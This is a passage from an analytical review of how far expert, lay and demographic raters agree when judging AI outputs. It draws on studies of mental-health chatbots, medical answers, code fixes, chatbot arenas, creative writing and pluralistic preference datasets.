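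All three clinicians gave the same grade in 336 of the 450 combinations of conversation and dimension. In 113, two agreed and the third differed, and in one, all three differed. Pairs of clinicians therefore agreed about 83% of the time, compared with about 28% expected by chance. Alpha was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82.

The researchers checked whether the form had inflated this figure. If a clinician saw no sign of suicide risk in a user, the form automatically marked the other four dimensions "not relevant", so a single agreement could count five times. The researchers removed the grades on those four dimensions wherever any rater had triggered the rule. In a separate check, they dropped the "not relevant" grades and treated a disagreement between best practice and high potential for harm as worse than one between neighbouring grades. Alpha stayed between 0.76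 and 0.81.

Neither check removes the effect of pooling the five dimensions. The clinicians gave the worst grade in 145 of 270 ratings of whether the chatbot had confirmed a risk, but in only 4 of 270 ratings of whether it had detected one. Two raters who ignored the conversations and gave each dimension its usual grade would therefore seem to agree more than chance would predict. Pooling probably inflates the alpha somewhat, though 0.77 is too high for pooling alone to explain.

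In 63 of 229 disagreements between two clinicians, one graded the conversation as best practice and the other as having high potential for harm. The worst fault decides the grade, so a different answer to a single item can move a conversation from one end of the scale to the other. The clinicians agreed least on whether the chatbot had guided the user towards human help, and were not unanimous on this in about a third of conversations.

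### Why the two studies came out so differently

Jafari and colleagues also calculated alpha across all their questions together, and this alpha can be compared more fairly with a pooled figure than their separate ICCs can. The two studies differed in almost every other respect.

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists | Six psychologists, counsellors and family therapists |
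| How they were chosen | For different specialties, outlooks and patients | From the staff of one company |
| What they rated | Single answers | Whole conversations |
| Form | Eight five-point scales | 30 specific items, converted into four grades |
| Calibration | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Spread of scores | Often bunched near the top | Across all four grades |
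| Pooled alpha | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The form is the most likely main cause. Some of the evidence comes from an experiment outside mental health that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues reported in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). They distinguish between asking raters to apply a rule and asking for their own view. A social media company enforcing its hate speech policy needs raters to apply that policy, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs them to give their own views, even when they disagree.

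To show the difference, they randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

| What the raters had | Average agreement | Kappa |
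|---|---|---|
| A request for their own view | 74% | 0.20 |
| A rule with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| A rule with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Raters were assigned to groups at random, so differences in their backgrounds are very unlikely to explain such a large gap. The detailed guidelines produced the agreement. Raters told to apply a vague rule agreed no more than those who gave their own view, and both groups were split over much the same posts.

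The psychiatrists' scales were more detailed than a short definition, but they still left much to individual judgement. To give a 5 for empathy, a psychiatrist had to decide that an answer conveyed "deep understanding and compassion". The VERA-MH form required fewer such judgements, and it also settled the question that had divided A and C. VERA-MH classes a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI as suboptimal, so clinicians should record the same fault whether they consider the reminder essential or a formality.

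An alpha of 0.77 therefore shows that the clinicians agreed the chatbot had failed to ask about suicidal thoughts, but not that they agreed the omission was dangerous. The rubric already classed that omission as "high potential for harm". Bentley and colleagues based the rubric's severity ratings on clinical guidelines and research, and on comments from outside clinicians, AI developers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts themselves.

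Rules like these have the advantage that outsiders can read them and object, whereas an average of three psychiatrists' scores gives them nothing to argue with. As Röttger and colleagues point out, disagreement is also easier to interpret when raters are applying a rule, because either someone has misapplied it or the rule needs revising. When raters give their own views, the scores can't show whether a split is a difference of opinion or a mistake.

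The clinicians at Spring Health read whole conversations, which gave them more context than the psychiatrists had, but experts can also agree about single answers. In *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected single replies to statements that would oblige an American therapist to stop and assess the danger. Three mental health experts checked each reply for five things: an explicit acknowledgement of the risk, empathy, encouragement to seek help, a specific resource such as a helpline, and an invitation to keep talking. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.775.

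These questions were easier than the ones the psychiatrists had faced, because it is simpler to see whether a reply expresses any empathy than to judge how good the empathy is. A reply can also express empathy and still be poor. ChatGPT expressed empathy every time but came second to last overall, largely because it seldom named the danger or gave a specific resource.

The effect of calibration is harder to assess. Both groups had some calibration, so its presence alone can't explain the difference, but the clinicians at Spring Health also received feedback while they worked. That feedback doesn't seem to have steadily increased their agreement. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after all 90. The training beforehand may have helped more, or the feedback may have kept their judgements from drifting apart.

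Jafari and colleagues are right that long discussion can produce conformity, which is weak evidence. But calibration can also reveal that raters have been answering different questions. If A and C had discussed what counts as a disclaimer, they could have agreed on how to apply the scale without either changing their mind about what chatbots owe their users. To separate the two effects, a study could record each rater's verdicts and reasons before and after the discussion.

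Working for the same employer could also have made the clinicians agree more. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may have shared institutional habits and rules for managing risk, and that the result may not hold for clinicians elsewhere. Jafari and colleagues, by contrast, chose psychiatrists who were likely to see things differently. These choices probably explain part of the gap between 0.15 and 0.77, but neither study shows how much.

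Another result suggests that much of the clinicians' agreement came from the form. The researchers gave GPT-4o the same items and instructions and asked it to grade the same conversations. It agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict at an alpha of 0.81. When they counted it as an additional rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. GPT-4o has never worked at Spring Health or treated a patient, so following the form evidently doesn't require clinical experience. However, the model has learned from a huge amount of text, some of it by clinicians, so it has some familiarity with how they talk.

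The AI graders were less dependable on the most serious faults. The four models tested missed between 15% and 23% of the cases in which most clinicians saw a high potential for harm. Overall alpha can be good despite such errors.

### Larger panels and other occupations

Most published figures fall between these extremes, though companies often report raw percentages that overstate agreement. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users with signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

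How good that agreement is depends on how many responses the clinicians approved. If they approved half, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved 80%, chance would give 68%, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI published neither the approval rate nor a figure corrected for chance. It also didn't say whether the clinicians were applying its written guides to ideal behaviour or giving their own opinions, which is especially important to know given the hate-speech experiment.

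OpenAI has also measured agreement beyond medicine. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), its benchmark of professional work, uses real tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and journalism. Graders from the relevant occupation compared an AI model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which, and either chose the better one or called it a tie. They had the request and all its reference files, and spent more than an hour on each comparison on average, taking much more care than most raters can.

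The graders agreed 71% of the time, counting half credit when one picked a winner and the other called a tie. Graders who picked winners at random would score 50%, or 56% if they also called ties a third of the time. On those assumptions, agreement corrected for chance is roughly 0.34 to 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that alpha and similar statistics suit their ordered verdicts less well, but alpha has a version for ordered data, which the VERA-MH researchers used.

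The graders gave their own views of quality, and they often considered structure, style and appearance as well as accuracy. Two competent accountants could choose different spreadsheets if one cared most about correct figures and the other about a clear layout. Graders also agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. If that pattern continues, experts will agree less as AI systems improve, because fewer comparisons will include an obvious failure.

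### Where 186 physicians disagreed

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, has by far the largest set of expert ratings. Physicians read an answer and a criterion, such as one about referring emergencies, and marked whether the answer met it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these marks by 186 physicians. Each combination of prompt, answer and criterion is a case, and nearly every case has marks from exactly two physicians.

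Physicians applying HealthBench's criteria split on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore roughly 0.36. The criteria are a kind of checklist, so checklists do not guarantee agreement. Three AI models, by majority vote, classified about 70% of the criteria as calling for a value judgement rather than a check of facts or procedure. Physicians disagreed more over criteria worded this way, but the wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

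Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the marks and the criterion for 15.8%. Neither factor explained the residual, which was the remaining 81.8%. The choice of doctor matters more than the 2.4% suggests, and not all of the residual is disagreement.

The 2.4% measures only general leniency. Suppose one physician passes only the answers that tell the patient to see a doctor, and another passes only the answers that don't. If each passes half of the answers, they are equally lenient, so identity explains none of the variance even though they disagree about every answer. When the researchers allowed for individual physicians treating particular criteria in their own way, this explained about half of the variance previously attributed to the criteria. Personal readings of a criterion therefore seem to matter perhaps three times as much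 as general leniency. A physician's strict view of disclaimers, like Rater C's, would be counted among these personal readings rather than in the 2.4%.

The residual includes real differences between cases as well as disagreement, because the analysis had no term for the individual case. If one answer met a criterion and another didn't, that difference went into the residual. The physicians' rate of disagreement gives a rough estimate of each part. A kappa of 0.36 means that about 36% of the variance comes from real differences between cases. The criteria account for 16 percentage points of that, and the other 20 are in the residual. The remaining 60 points or so of the residual come from physicians disagreeing about the same case for some reason other than leniency.

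Some of that disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. Nobody marked the same HealthBench case twice, and the three psychiatrists scored each answer only once, so neither study measured this. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked again at slides with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If raters of AI behaviour are similarly inconsistent, asking them again and averaging each person's ratings would remove part of what looks like a difference in outlook.

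Missing information seems to be another cause. A separate group of physicians had classified the prompts by the kind of uncertainty in them. Judgements split in 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out context the user could have supplied. Where the medicine was uncertain, the figure was 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. Physicians apparently find it harder to agree about an answer when they have to guess the user's age, history and symptoms than when the medical question is open.

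Rater B made the same point about the psychiatrists' task, saying that each psychiatrist might have imagined a different person behind the prompt. If one pictures a tired parent and another pictures somebody who attempted suicide last year, they can score the same reply differently and both be sensible. Giving raters more background should therefore reduce disagreement, but it won't remove most of it, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

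### Does shared experience produce the agreement?

If expert judgements held only among people who do the same work, we would expect close colleagues to agree and others not to. None of these studies isolates the effect of shared experience, because each compared professionals with other professionals and none varied the raters' experience while keeping the rating form, training and material the same.

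The closest thing to a test comes from HealthBench data, which Borgohain and Mariathas used to check whether physicians agreed more when they rated cases in their own specialty. They found no effect. But they didn't know the physicians' specialties, so they inferred each one from the cases the physician had rated. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases belonged to the inferred specialty. They say they could have missed a real effect.

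The mental-health studies partly support the sceptic. Three people with the same medical specialty agreed far less than a mixed group of psychologists, counsellors and family therapists, so sharing a profession is not enough for close agreement, and sharing exactly the same profession doesn't seem necessary. The sceptic could reply that the mixed group shared a workplace with its own rules about suicide risk, which is a closer tie than a profession. GPT-4o's marks are evidence against that reply, but they don't refute it, because the people who wrote the form came from the same workplace and may have built its habits into the items.

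Bentley and colleagues suggest having clinicians from other organisations rate the same 90 conversations with the same form, which could settle much of this. If agreement was also about 0.77, both among these clinicians and between them and Spring Health's staff, the common employer would matter little. If they agreed among themselves but not with Spring Health's staff, the sceptic would have evidence that the original ratings reflect the workplace.

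## Do people inside a line of work judge AI output differently from outsiders?

If expert judgements of AI output hold only for people in the same line of work, outsiders should often judge the same output differently. Researchers have made versions of this comparison in software, writing, general chat, nutrition, teaching and business. Insiders and outsiders do often disagree, but how much that matters depends on why they disagree.

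Suppose an AI system changes a program that exports reports, and the programmer who maintains it rejects the change, though a programmer from another company would have accepted it. The maintainer may have spotted that the export crashes when a report is empty. Or both programmers may see that the new code is fast but hard to read, and the maintainer minds more because she will have to edit it for years. Or she may object that the AI put its error messages in the main file, when her project keeps them in a separate one.

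A crash is a reason for anyone to reject the change, including users who can't read code, and the other programmer would probably agree once he saw it. But someone who will run the export only once may reasonably prefer speed to readability, and another project may have the opposite rule about error messages. So the insider's verdict should hold for everyone if she has found an error that outsiders miss, but not if she only weighs the same features differently or applies a local convention.

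### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI systems fix real problems in open-source software, and automated tests decide whether each fix works. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported how maintainers, the people who run such projects, judged the fixes. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. They said whether they would merge each change (accept it into the project) without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written it. The newest of the five models that wrote the changes was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

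Maintainers also reject some human work, so as a baseline METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

The division makes sense if maintainers accept 68% of good changes, whoever wrote them, and never accept bad ones. An acceptance rate of 34% then means half the changes were good. If maintainers sometimes accept bad changes, fewer than half were good. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so the score in this example could be anywhere from about 42% to 62%.

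The 68% also shows that insiders on the same project did not reliably agree about what to merge. All 47 human changes had already been merged, but the maintainers who reviewed them later would have rejected about a third. Some of this disagreement may have arisen because the maintainers were reviewing old code without the automated checks they normally use. Many of their objections were probably minor, since they rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to being ready.

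The maintainers rejected some AI changes because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, which are errors by anyone's standards. They rejected others for poor "code quality", METR's label for faults such as wordy code and departures from the project's standards. This label covers both faults that maintainers and outsiders might weigh differently and breaches of local convention. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so a model can please maintainers more without solving many more problems.

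METR compared the maintainers with automated tests, not with outside programmers. Its study therefore shows that the tests miss faults, but not that only insiders can find them. A capable programmer who had never worked on scikit-learn might run the code and find that a change doesn't fix the problem, and could learn many of the conventions from the project's written guidelines. To support the access claim, researchers would need to show that such programmers, reviewing the same changes, miss real errors that the maintainers caught.

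The maintainers' authority to refuse a change is a separate matter, because it comes from running the project and having to keep the code working.

### Crowd votes and expert votes

On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the site, used graduate students at Berkeley as experts to judge samples of 160 of these contests. The table shows how often two of the students agreed with the site's users and with each other. The kappas in brackets are rough estimates based on how often the users and each student preferred GPT-4 Turbo.

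| | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Users and expert 1 | 72.8% (−0.07) | 73.8% (0.20) |
| Users and expert 2 | 77.8% (0.18) | 83.1% (0.42) |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% (0.51) | 79.4% (0.16) |

The agreement percentages are fairly high, but raters would often have agreed by chance because GPT-4 Turbo won between 76% and 89% of the comparisons whoever was judging. The kappas are also uncertain, because the samples are small and a different way of handling ties could change the values. In the comparisons with Llama 2, the experts agreed with each other much more than with the users, but in those with GPT-3.5, expert 2 agreed with the users more than with expert 1.

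The paper attributes the gap between users and experts mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. If so, the experts' verdict is better for everybody, but the result is stronger evidence for the value of careful checking than for the value of expertise. The experts were students, and they were not insiders in most of the subjects that people ask chatbots about. They had instructions to check facts with a search engine, and they spent three to five minutes on each contest. A user with the same instructions and time might have caught the same errors.

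*VisionArena* (2024), a study of similar votes on questions about images, found that experts agreed with each other only five percentage points more often than they agreed with users (77% of contests against 72%, excluding ties). The experts were doctoral students. Model rankings based on the experts' votes and on the users' votes correlated at 0.87. A ranking of models can therefore hold for another group of raters even when many individual verdicts do not.

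In July 2026 the site, now called Arena, reported a more direct test of whether votes reflect accuracy. Automated agents checked more than two million claims from its contests, and a model's popularity with voters was only weakly related to its accuracy. Some difference is expected, since a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but helps nobody. But Arena also warns that a long answer full of facts may win votes because it seems thorough, even though it contains errors. Arena did not ask specialists to vote on the same answers, so nobody knows how many of those errors they would have noticed.

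Arena also publishes an Expert leaderboard, but experts do not necessarily cast the votes. An AI model picks out questions that seem to come from an expert, about 5.5% of the total (LMArena, *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, 2025). Rankings on these questions can be very different from rankings on general questions. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were nearly tied on general questions, with 1460 and 1465 points, but Opus led by 105 points on expert questions. On the usual scale, that lead means winning about 65% of the time. This may only show that Opus is better at hard questions, in ways that outsiders would also notice.

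### Poems and prose

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published an experiment with poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports that readers correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Other readers tended to rate the imitations higher than the real poems. Most participants knew little about poetry, and 90.4% read it a few times a year or less, as Davis (2024) notes in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. But the more experienced readers were no better at telling the poems apart, which seems to count against the idea that insiders notice things in AI output that outsiders miss.

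Davis, a computer scientist, shows that a simple rule about rhyme and stanza form would have sorted about 88% of the poems correctly, because most of the imitations were in rhymed four-line stanzas. The experienced readers presumably knew something about human poetry but not what ChatGPT's poems looked like. Experience in a field helps a judge detect a fault only if the judge has seen faults of that kind before, and in 2024 few readers of poetry had studied poems by a chatbot.

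The preference for the imitations looks more like a difference in what readers value. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked them partly because they were easier to understand, and Davis agrees. He finds the imitations banal and the real poems far better, but accepts that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be reasonable. A reader with only two minutes may want a clear mood more than lines that improve with study.

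The experiment had no group of trained readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) included one in a study of prose, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers, who never rated their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human passages with AI ones without knowing which was which.

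At first the models had only the instructions and sample passages that the human writers had. The researchers then fine-tuned one of them, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures for the prompted models were converted from the published odds ratios.

| AI passage from | Question | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
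|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models | Which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model | Which is better written? | 58% | 70% |

Trained writers and general readers reached opposite verdicts on the quality of the prompted models' output. The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did (a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08), so the writers seem to have shared a standard.

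Clichés explain part of the difference. Software for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages, and the more machine-like it rated a passage, the less the trained writers liked it, while the general readers did not mind. The number of clichés in a passage accounted for about 16% of this effect among the trained writers. Noticing a cliché takes wide reading, so they probably detected something that many general readers missed. But how badly a cliché spoils a passage depends partly on the reader, because a phrase that is stale to someone who has read it many times may still be vivid to someone who has rarely seen it.

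The trained writers may also have marked some passages down because they guessed a machine had written them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed data from 230 of Porter and Machery's readers, who had rated poems without knowing who wrote them and then guessed the authors. Readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a person had written a poem for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale. They may have taken quality as a sign of a human author, or enjoyed a poem more because they already suspected one. If belief affects enjoyment, hiding who wrote each text does not fully protect a comparison from prejudice against AI, which professional writers have more reason than most people to hold.

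Fine-tuning removed most of the obvious signs of AI writing. The detector flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, and clichés no longer explained a measurable part of the trained writers' choices. The trained writers now preferred the AI passages to their colleagues' work, though by a smaller margin than the general readers did. Their earlier verdict therefore seems to have been a reaction to flaws in the particular passages, and is unlikely to have been mainly loyalty to colleagues or to the conventions of writing programmes.

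A publisher could have used the trained writers' verdicts on the prompted passages to find clichés, but not to predict general readers' choices, because most of those readers chose the other passage.

### Different criteria for the same answer

Insiders and outsiders can differ before they read an answer, because they want different things from it. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts in nutrition and in maths teaching to write criteria for judging AI answers, along with lay users who had sought expert help in one of those fields. Both groups wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then revised them after reading an AI system's output.

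The experts wanted answers that were factually sound, prevented misconceptions and had long-term value. The lay users thought in the shorter term and cared more about whether an answer was easy to use and well presented. Both groups added criteria after reading the output, the experts in response to errors and the lay users in response to gaps.

An expert who adds a criterion because she has found an error has noticed a real problem, but when she raises a long-term concern, it is harder to tell whether she has noticed a problem or just has different priorities. Suppose a dietitian objects that a meal plan will not control a man's blood sugar over the next ten years, while he likes the plan because it is easy to follow. If he didn't know about the risk and would change his mind on hearing of it, she has told him a fact that matters by his own standards. If he knows about the risk and still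 prefers the easy plan, they weigh the same considerations differently, and her verdict isn't necessarily right for him. He may also know something she doesn't, such as that he would abandon a stricter plan within a week.

Some of the judgements maths teachers make rest on convention. A teacher might reject a correct explanation because it uses a method that her state's curriculum introduces a year later. That is a good reason not to give the explanation to her pupils, but it is irrelevant to an adult learning maths alone.

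Szymanski and colleagues compared the criteria that experts and lay users wrote, not their verdicts on the output, so the two groups might still have preferred the same answers. The groups' criteria also became more alike after they had read the output, because everybody began to write about what it contained. Some of the initial difference may therefore have arisen because people didn't think of everything they cared about.

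### Engineers and business experts on the same ideas

A company may also need judgements from two kinds of insider. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected experts' scores for 307 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. Technical experts judged whether the patented technology could support the product, how novel the idea was and what advantage it had over competitors. Business experts judged whether companies needed the product and how large its market was. Both groups scored specificity, meaning how clearly a reader could picture the product.

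Specificity is therefore the only quality on which the two professions can be compared, but Hirota and colleagues do not report how much the two agreed with each other. Overall agreement on specificity was close to zero, with an alpha of 0.06 for ideas in language technology and 0.04 for ideas in materials chemistry. These low values could come from disagreement between the professions or within each of them.

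Experts within each group also disagreed with one another. In the same two fields, technical experts had alphas of −0.03 and −0.28 on whether the technology would work, and business experts had −0.23 and 0.05 on whether the need was real. Agreement was higher on a few qualities, such as market size in language technology, where alpha was 0.48. Hirota and colleagues report that the experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the better half. Their measure divides the number of ideas that both experts favoured by the number that at least one favoured. Two experts who each picked half of the ideas at random would score about 0.33, and some of the published values are barely higher.

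Still, each expert's standards were consistent enough that an AI model shown that expert's earlier scores usually predicted the later ones better than a model shown other people's scores. For example, one expert gave 2 out of 5 for innovativeness to an idea for adapting medical-record software to different hospital staff. The model shown this expert's scores also gave it a 2, while the model shown other experts' scores gave it a 4. Both models described the idea as a plausible extension of existing technology, but they applied different standards for how new an idea has to be to earn a high score.

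Differences like this come from how individuals weigh the same features, so a company that asks one engineer and one business expert could easily mistake a personal standard for a professional one. To find out whether the professions differ, the company would need to have several people from each score the same qualities of the same ideas, then check whether the scores differ more between the professions than within them.

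## Do ratings from one population hold for another?

Two people who do the same job can still differ in country, religion, age or politics. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) illustrates how two groups of users can want different answers to the same message with the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply speaks of the strength that faith can bring, and another says that healing takes time and doesn't mention religion. A bereavement counsellor could say a lot about both replies, but which one comforts a person depends partly on their beliefs.

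### The first datasets that recorded who the raters were

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful answer. One part has 990 conversations, rated by 173 people in the United States and India. The other has 350 conversations, and 123 Americans each rated all of them. The usual number is three to five raters per conversation. The researchers excluded 19 of the 123 raters for careless work.

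Some characteristics influenced the ratings more than others, but people within each ethnic group still disagreed a lot. Which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latino raters scored highest on a standard reliability statistic, while white raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular verdict.

Safety experts at the company also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of all the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. The raters were more lenient even though a "yes" to any one of 16 questions counted as unsafe. But these experts write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a policy while the raters gave their own opinions.

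For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked to chatbots about topics they chose, including controversial ones, and scored replies from 21 models. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and a Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this is probably chance, because random samples of 100 people from the whole pool also ranked the top ten models quite differently. Rankings also changed with the kind of conversation, so differences in the topics people chose could be mistaken for differences in taste.

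Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, non-white Americans tended to get a model they liked less than the one a representative group would have chosen. Even the most popular model satisfied fewer than half of the American participants. Shown next to three others picked at random, it had a 45% chance of being a given person's favourite, compared with 25% if favourites were random.

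### How one group's preference reaches everyone

Suppose 70% of a company's raters choose the secular reply to the grieving user 80% of the time, and the other 30% choose the religious reply 80% of the time. The secular reply is then chosen in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to these choices scores it about half a point higher than the religious reply.

If the company trains the chatbot hard enough on these scores, every user will get the secular reply almost every time, rather than 62% of the time. Developers usually limit how much training can change a model, so the real effect is less extreme, but a modest majority among raters can still lead the chatbot to give one reply far more often than the other.

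If the users resemble the raters, 62% of them get the reply they would have chosen, but only 38% do if the company launches the same chatbot in a country where the proportions are reversed. The company could not have predicted this drop by testing the reward model on more raters from the original pool, which is roughly what OpenAI did with InstructGPT. A reward model can sometimes do better when the message contains a clue, such as a mention of the user's church.

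### Preferences for answers that nobody offered

The 30% in this example could choose a religious reply. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that raters would often not have that option. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose between four answers. The researchers had selected two of the answers to represent opposite values and a third to represent a balance between them. One set of answers ranged from traditional and religious to secular, and another from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression.

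In all five countries, people's average choices centred on the balanced answer, and substantial shares leaned in each direction. When 21 AI models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of participants leaned as far that way as the models did. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional values and security.

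The spread among people is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Each participant saw 20 requests, about seven for each pair of values. Someone who picked between the three selected answers at random would also score near the middle on average, but would typically land about 0.15 away from it on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the people who seemed to lean one way may therefore have had no settled view. This doesn't affect the finding about the models, which repeatedly gave similar answers.

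That similarity limits what a model can learn from raters. When a model wrote four answers in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets included one expressing traditional values. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to simulate raters who consistently preferred one kind of value. Training a chatbot on these raters' choices between ordinary answers barely changed it, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When it was trained on choices between the deliberately varied answers, the chatbot expressed the preferred value better than the original did in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

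So a company could recruit raters from every country it serves and still learn little about where those raters differ. The researchers used the varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the five countries. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt.

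### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested whether the choice of rater group changes the finished model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers that a model without safety training gave to gender-related prompts. They report fairly large differences between groups. For example, men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did.

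These percentages come from a statistical model that normally describes odds rather than scores. If they do describe odds, the differences are smaller than they sound. The table converts them for a case in which the comparison group splits evenly.

| Group compared | Statement | Reported difference | Comparison group agreeing | Other group agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | The answer is toxic | 18% lower | 50% | 45% |
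| Conservatives with liberals | It shows emotional awareness | 27% higher | 50% | 56% |
| Black with white raters | It shows emotional awareness | 44% higher | 50% | 59% |
| Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | It is helpful | 40.6% lower | 50% | 37% |

In the third row, two white raters chosen at random would disagree 50% of the time, two Black raters 48%, and one rater from each group 50%. Raters from different groups are therefore about as likely to disagree on that answer as raters from the same group. Ali and colleagues also found low agreement within groups, with alphas for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

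Even a small difference between groups' ratings can affect a trained model if the difference is consistent. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models on one group's ratings at a time, without a separate reward model. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was similar. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points.

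Ali and colleagues call the higher scores improvements, but the scores came from GPT-4o-mini, not from members of the groups. Black raters had been more likely to call an answer emotionally aware. A model trained on their verdicts may have learned a broader standard for emotional awareness, and a grader with a narrower standard would give its answers lower scores. To find out whether verdicts transfer, the researchers would have needed to ask both Black and white raters whether they preferred the model trained on Black raters' verdicts.

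How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, training on averages by 22.9, and training on majority votes by 15.8. Training only on answers where all raters agreed cut it by 3.9. That last figure is unsurprising, since raters agreed completely on only about 15% of answers, which left little to train on. The gap between averages and majority votes is more informative, because both methods turn the ratings of an answer into one label. If two people find an answer harmless and a third finds it very toxic, the average keeps some of the third person's objection, while the majority vote discards it.

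### Whose opinions reward models score highly

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, took 493 questions from American opinion surveys, paired each with its possible answers, and had seven publicly available reward models score every pair. She converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups.

How closely the percentages matched depended mostly on the reward model. In a similar test with PRISM's participants, overall match ranged from 0.73 for the worst model to 0.93 for the best, where 1 is perfect. But the order of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order was most consistent for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much less consistent for ethnic groups (0.30). The reward models matched Southerners and people with less formal education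 best, which is surprising given how secular the chatbots' own answers were in Zhang and colleagues' study.

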